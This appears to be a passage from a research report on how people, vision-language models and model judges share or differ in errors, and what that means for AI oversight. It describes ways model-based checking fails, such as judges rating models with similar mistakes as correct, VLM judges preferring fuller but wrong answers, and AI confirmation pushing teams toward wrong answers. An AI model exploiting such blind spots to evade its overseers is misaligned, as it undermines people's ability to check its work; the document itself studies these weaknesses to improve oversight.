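People and models also tended to miss different kinds of question. Of the questions that most people got wrong but the eleven strongest text-generating models got right, 76% came from three benchmarks that make up only 30% of the set. Many of these questions concern small details in large images, which people may not have been able to see because they couldn't zoom in. Of the 518 questions that people answered correctly, only two were missed by nine or more of the eleven models. Each model failed on a largely different set of these questions, so a person would often catch its errors, and another model might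 too.

On silhouettes, 34 of the 45 models Athreya and Malladi tested were more accurate than the human participants. Thirty of those 34 agreed with people's errors less than people agreed with each other's. The other four, led by Claude Opus 4.6, reached the human level of agreement. The study used only 80 images, too few to rank these four reliably, but it shows that a model can be more accurate than people and still tend to get the same pictures wrong.

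None of these tests used illusions, so κ for illusions has to be inferred from the experiments on altered figures and on how a picture looks. When asked about the facts of a standard figure, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely makes the human error. Models that recall a stock answer fail on altered figures that most people get right. Both patterns would produce a low κ. A blurred or faint figure could produce a high κ even if models and people don't see in the same way, because it would be hard for both.

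### Models that share errors with each other

When one model checks another, what matters is the overlap between models, which could be large even if neither model makes human errors.

Asking the same model again is a weak check on its answer. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) ran six VLMs three times on pictures of winding paths, where the correct answer was a sequence of eight colours. Agreement between runs of the same model (κ) ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42–74% of cases. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) found that models repeated 64–83% of their errors in clicking on objects, and that a second model gave better warning of these errors because it shared only part of the tendency to make them.

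Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how the overlap in models' errors changes as models improve. Error consistency overstates similarity because it counts two different wrong answers as agreement, so they built a measure from the probability each model gives to each answer option. They sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

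Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A judge that shares a misconception with the model it is grading may mark the resulting error as correct. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

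A natural remedy for shared errors is to choose a checker from another model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open language models from five families. They trained linear probes to read from each model's activations whether it judged a statement true, then counted how often two models accepted the same false statement.

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
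| False statements both accepted, first type | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False statements both accepted, second type | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Switching to a model from a different family reliably lowered the correlation but barely changed the joint miss rate, because only about half of the shared errors came from the correlation term in the formula. The rest came from a × b, which depends on accuracy alone. The share of false statements that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so someone choosing a checker would do better to measure particular pairs than to rely on whether the models come from different families.

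Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. The overseer asks about a statement and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models each accept both statements, they must share an error. The overseer could test judgments about a pair of lines the same way, by asking whether they are equal and then whether they differ. But a model that recalls "equal" for every Müller-Lyer figure would answer both questions consistently, so the check would miss its errors.

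Adding more judges helps less when their errors are correlated. A panel of k judges with an average error correlation of ρ is equivalent to roughly k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine language models, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with an expected count of less than one if their errors had been independent.

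These three studies of different models checking one another used text, but a panel of VLMs could have the same problem with pictures. Alzahrani and colleagues found that when models miscount something in an altered picture, they mostly give the usual number, so several could easily agree that a four-eared rabbit has two ears.

### Judges that prefer the fuller answer

An overseer can also fail by rewarding the wrong quality. Developers often use a VLM to choose the better of two answers to a question about an image. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* that such judges tend to choose the answer with more explanation, facts or detail, even when that answer conflicts with the image. The paper calls this informativeness bias.

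In one of their examples, a VLM had to choose between two answers to a question about a park's name. One answer was, correctly, that the picture doesn't show the name. The other gave a name and the detail that it is inscribed on a bench. The VLM chose the second answer, although it had answered correctly when asked the question directly. As with the blue bananas, the model didn't use information it had.

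To measure the bias, Zou and colleagues gave GPT-4o each question and both answers without the image, and asked which answer was more informative. They then split the items by whether human annotators had preferred the more informative answer. The bias is a judge's accuracy on the items where annotators had preferred it minus the judge's accuracy on the rest.

| GPT-4o as judge | More informative answer is better | More informative answer is worse | All items |
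|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 85.3% | 26.3% | 66.5% |
| Compared with its own answer | 80.7% | 31.8% | 65.1% |
| With the proposed remedy | 90.1% | 45.3% | 75.8% |

GPT-4o's bias was 85.3 − 26.3 = 59.0 points. It did far worse than chance when the fuller answer was the worse one, but this was hard to see in its overall score because only 32% of the items were of that kind. Removing the image lowered its accuracy by just one point, so it was hardly using the picture. Length explains part of the bias, which was still 44.6 points when the two answers were about equally long.

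GPT-4o supplied the informativeness labels, so its own bias score partly compares its judgments with its own labels. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 90-billion-parameter Llama model also showed the bias, at 40.6 and 52.9 points. It is unknown whether people share it, because Zou and colleagues treated the annotators' choices as correct by definition.

The proposed remedy, BIRCH, has the judge first correct both answers against the image and merge them into one reference text, then compare the original answers with that text. The reference covers the details in both answers, so the judge doesn't reject a true detail just because its own short answer left it out. In a timing test on another model, BIRCH roughly doubled the time per item, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds. It improved every model tested, but GPT-4o still scored below 50% when the fuller answer was the worse one.

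The bias could make recall worse on altered illusions. A reply that names the Müller-Lyer illusion and explains why the lines only seem to differ is more informative than "the bottom line is longer". If the bottom line really is longer, a biased judge would favour the wrong reply.

### What people and models gained from working together

Human-AI complementarity means that a person and a model do better together than either does alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested for it in reading, knowledge, factual search and the detection of deception. More than 420 people and GPT-5 Mini answered the same text questions. On the test items, the majority human answer was right 49.9% of the time and the model's answer 68.9%. Using each side's stated confidence to choose between their answers gave 69.3% accuracy, but the study was far too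 small to distinguish that 0.4-point gain from chance.

The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items, so even always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have given about 78% accuracy. If their errors had been independent, the model would have been wrong and people right on about 15.5% of items (the model's 31.1% error rate × people's 49.9% accuracy). The shortfall implies an error correlation of roughly 0.3, the value in the worked example above. Some of that correlation must come from difficulty, since people answered 12.5% correctly and the model 19.3% on a set of expert-level questions that most participants had no chance of answering.

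Even the useful 8.9% was hard to find, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the three deception tasks, its confidence did not indicate accuracy. Those tasks also showed some of the clearest differences between people and the model. People spotted social manipulation and signs of everyday fraud, while the model was better at finding technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations.

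When people saw the model's answers, they mostly adopted its correct ones and did not catch many of its errors. Xu and colleagues gave people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the items where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on items the model got right but by only 5.3 points on items it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance.

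Shared errors can do further damage once people see that a model agrees with them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with AI help. The teams normally failed to adopt correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped. When one AI had confirmed their wrong answer, this rose to 64.5%. Each judge should therefore answer before seeing the other's answer. Otherwise the second judgment may depend on the first, and their agreement will be weaker evidence than it seems.

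### The case for and against human-like errors

According to *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), people can use what they know about other people to predict a human-like system, but a system with the same strengths and weaknesses as its user adds little to what the user can already do.

The first side has two further arguments about VLMs. Someone who asks about "the darker square" in the checker shadow illusion means the one that looks darker, so replying that the pixel values are equal doesn't answer the question. A designer could also use a model that makes the same errors as people to predict when readers will misjudge a chart.

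The second side can cite the inspector who overestimates a length because of the lines around it, since a model with the same illusion will approve the measurement. If a model counts two ears on a four-eared rabbit, almost anyone who looks at the rabbit would notice the error. But few people would expect that error, and someone who trusts the model may not look.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether the benefits of being human-like require human-like errors. Predictability doesn't seem to require them, since people know when to rely on a calculator even though it is nothing like a person. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, 577 people watched an AI tool draw diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it. Seeing more errors lowered their bids, from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after five. Whether the errors came on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference. However,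 the experiment measured willingness to use the tool, not how well people caught its mistakes.

A model also doesn't have to be fooled by an illusion to understand how people see it. Mao and colleagues trained a LLaVA model on questions about what people perceive and questions about what the pixels show, and it could usually give whichever answer was asked for. Such a model is more useful than one that can only make the human error.

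Human-like errors would help models most in forecasting people's answers, but current models don't reliably make them. Kang and colleagues asked 12 models to predict what people would answer under particular viewing conditions, such as after an 80-millisecond glimpse. The instruction changed 9–60% of the models' answers without bringing them closer to people's. The models' accuracy varied by at most 3 points between conditions, compared with 14 for people, so they also failed to predict how much a glimpse lowers people's accuracy.

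### Which errors suit which task

| Task | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|
| Measuring length, shade or angle | An overseer without the human illusion, preferably software that measures pixels |
| Understanding a description such as "the darker square" | Human-like answers about appearance, with the facts available separately |
| Forecasting where people will be fooled | Human-like errors in principle, but tests on people in practice |
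| Finding small details in large images | A model to check people |
| Counting unusual parts or recognising hidden figures | A person to check models |
| Checking another model's answers | An accurate checker whose errors have been compared with that model's |

The evidence is strongest for counting, where people rarely make the models' mistakes. For measurement, whether the model errs depends on the picture. A model that recalls the answer "equal" will catch a person's error on a standard illusion but make its own error on an altered one. An overseer could instead use software that finds the ends of each line and counts the pixels between them, without relying on a person or a VLM to judge the length.

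How well a model forecasts people's errors also depends on how familiar the case is. Claude Sonnet 5.5 can usually say which line in a Müller-Lyer figure people will call longer. For a new chart or web page, where people's and models' errors often differ, a small test with real readers is safer than relying on a model's forecast. Athreya and Malladi warn against using a model in place of viewers just because it did well on another task.

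Neither people nor models are yet clearly better at grouping many small cues into a figure. In *GestaltBench* (2026), the best VLM scored 88% on one kind of puzzle, where people averaged 71%, but only 18% on another, where people averaged 89%. Only seven people took part. An overseer would have to test both people and models on the kind of pictures it needs judged before deciding which should check the other.

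For ratings and diagnoses, the most useful precaution is to control what each judge, human or model, sees. A number printed on a photograph or a colleague's wrong diagnosis can push both towards the same answer, even if they process images quite differently. Hiding this information from one of them makes their errors less correlated without changing either judge.
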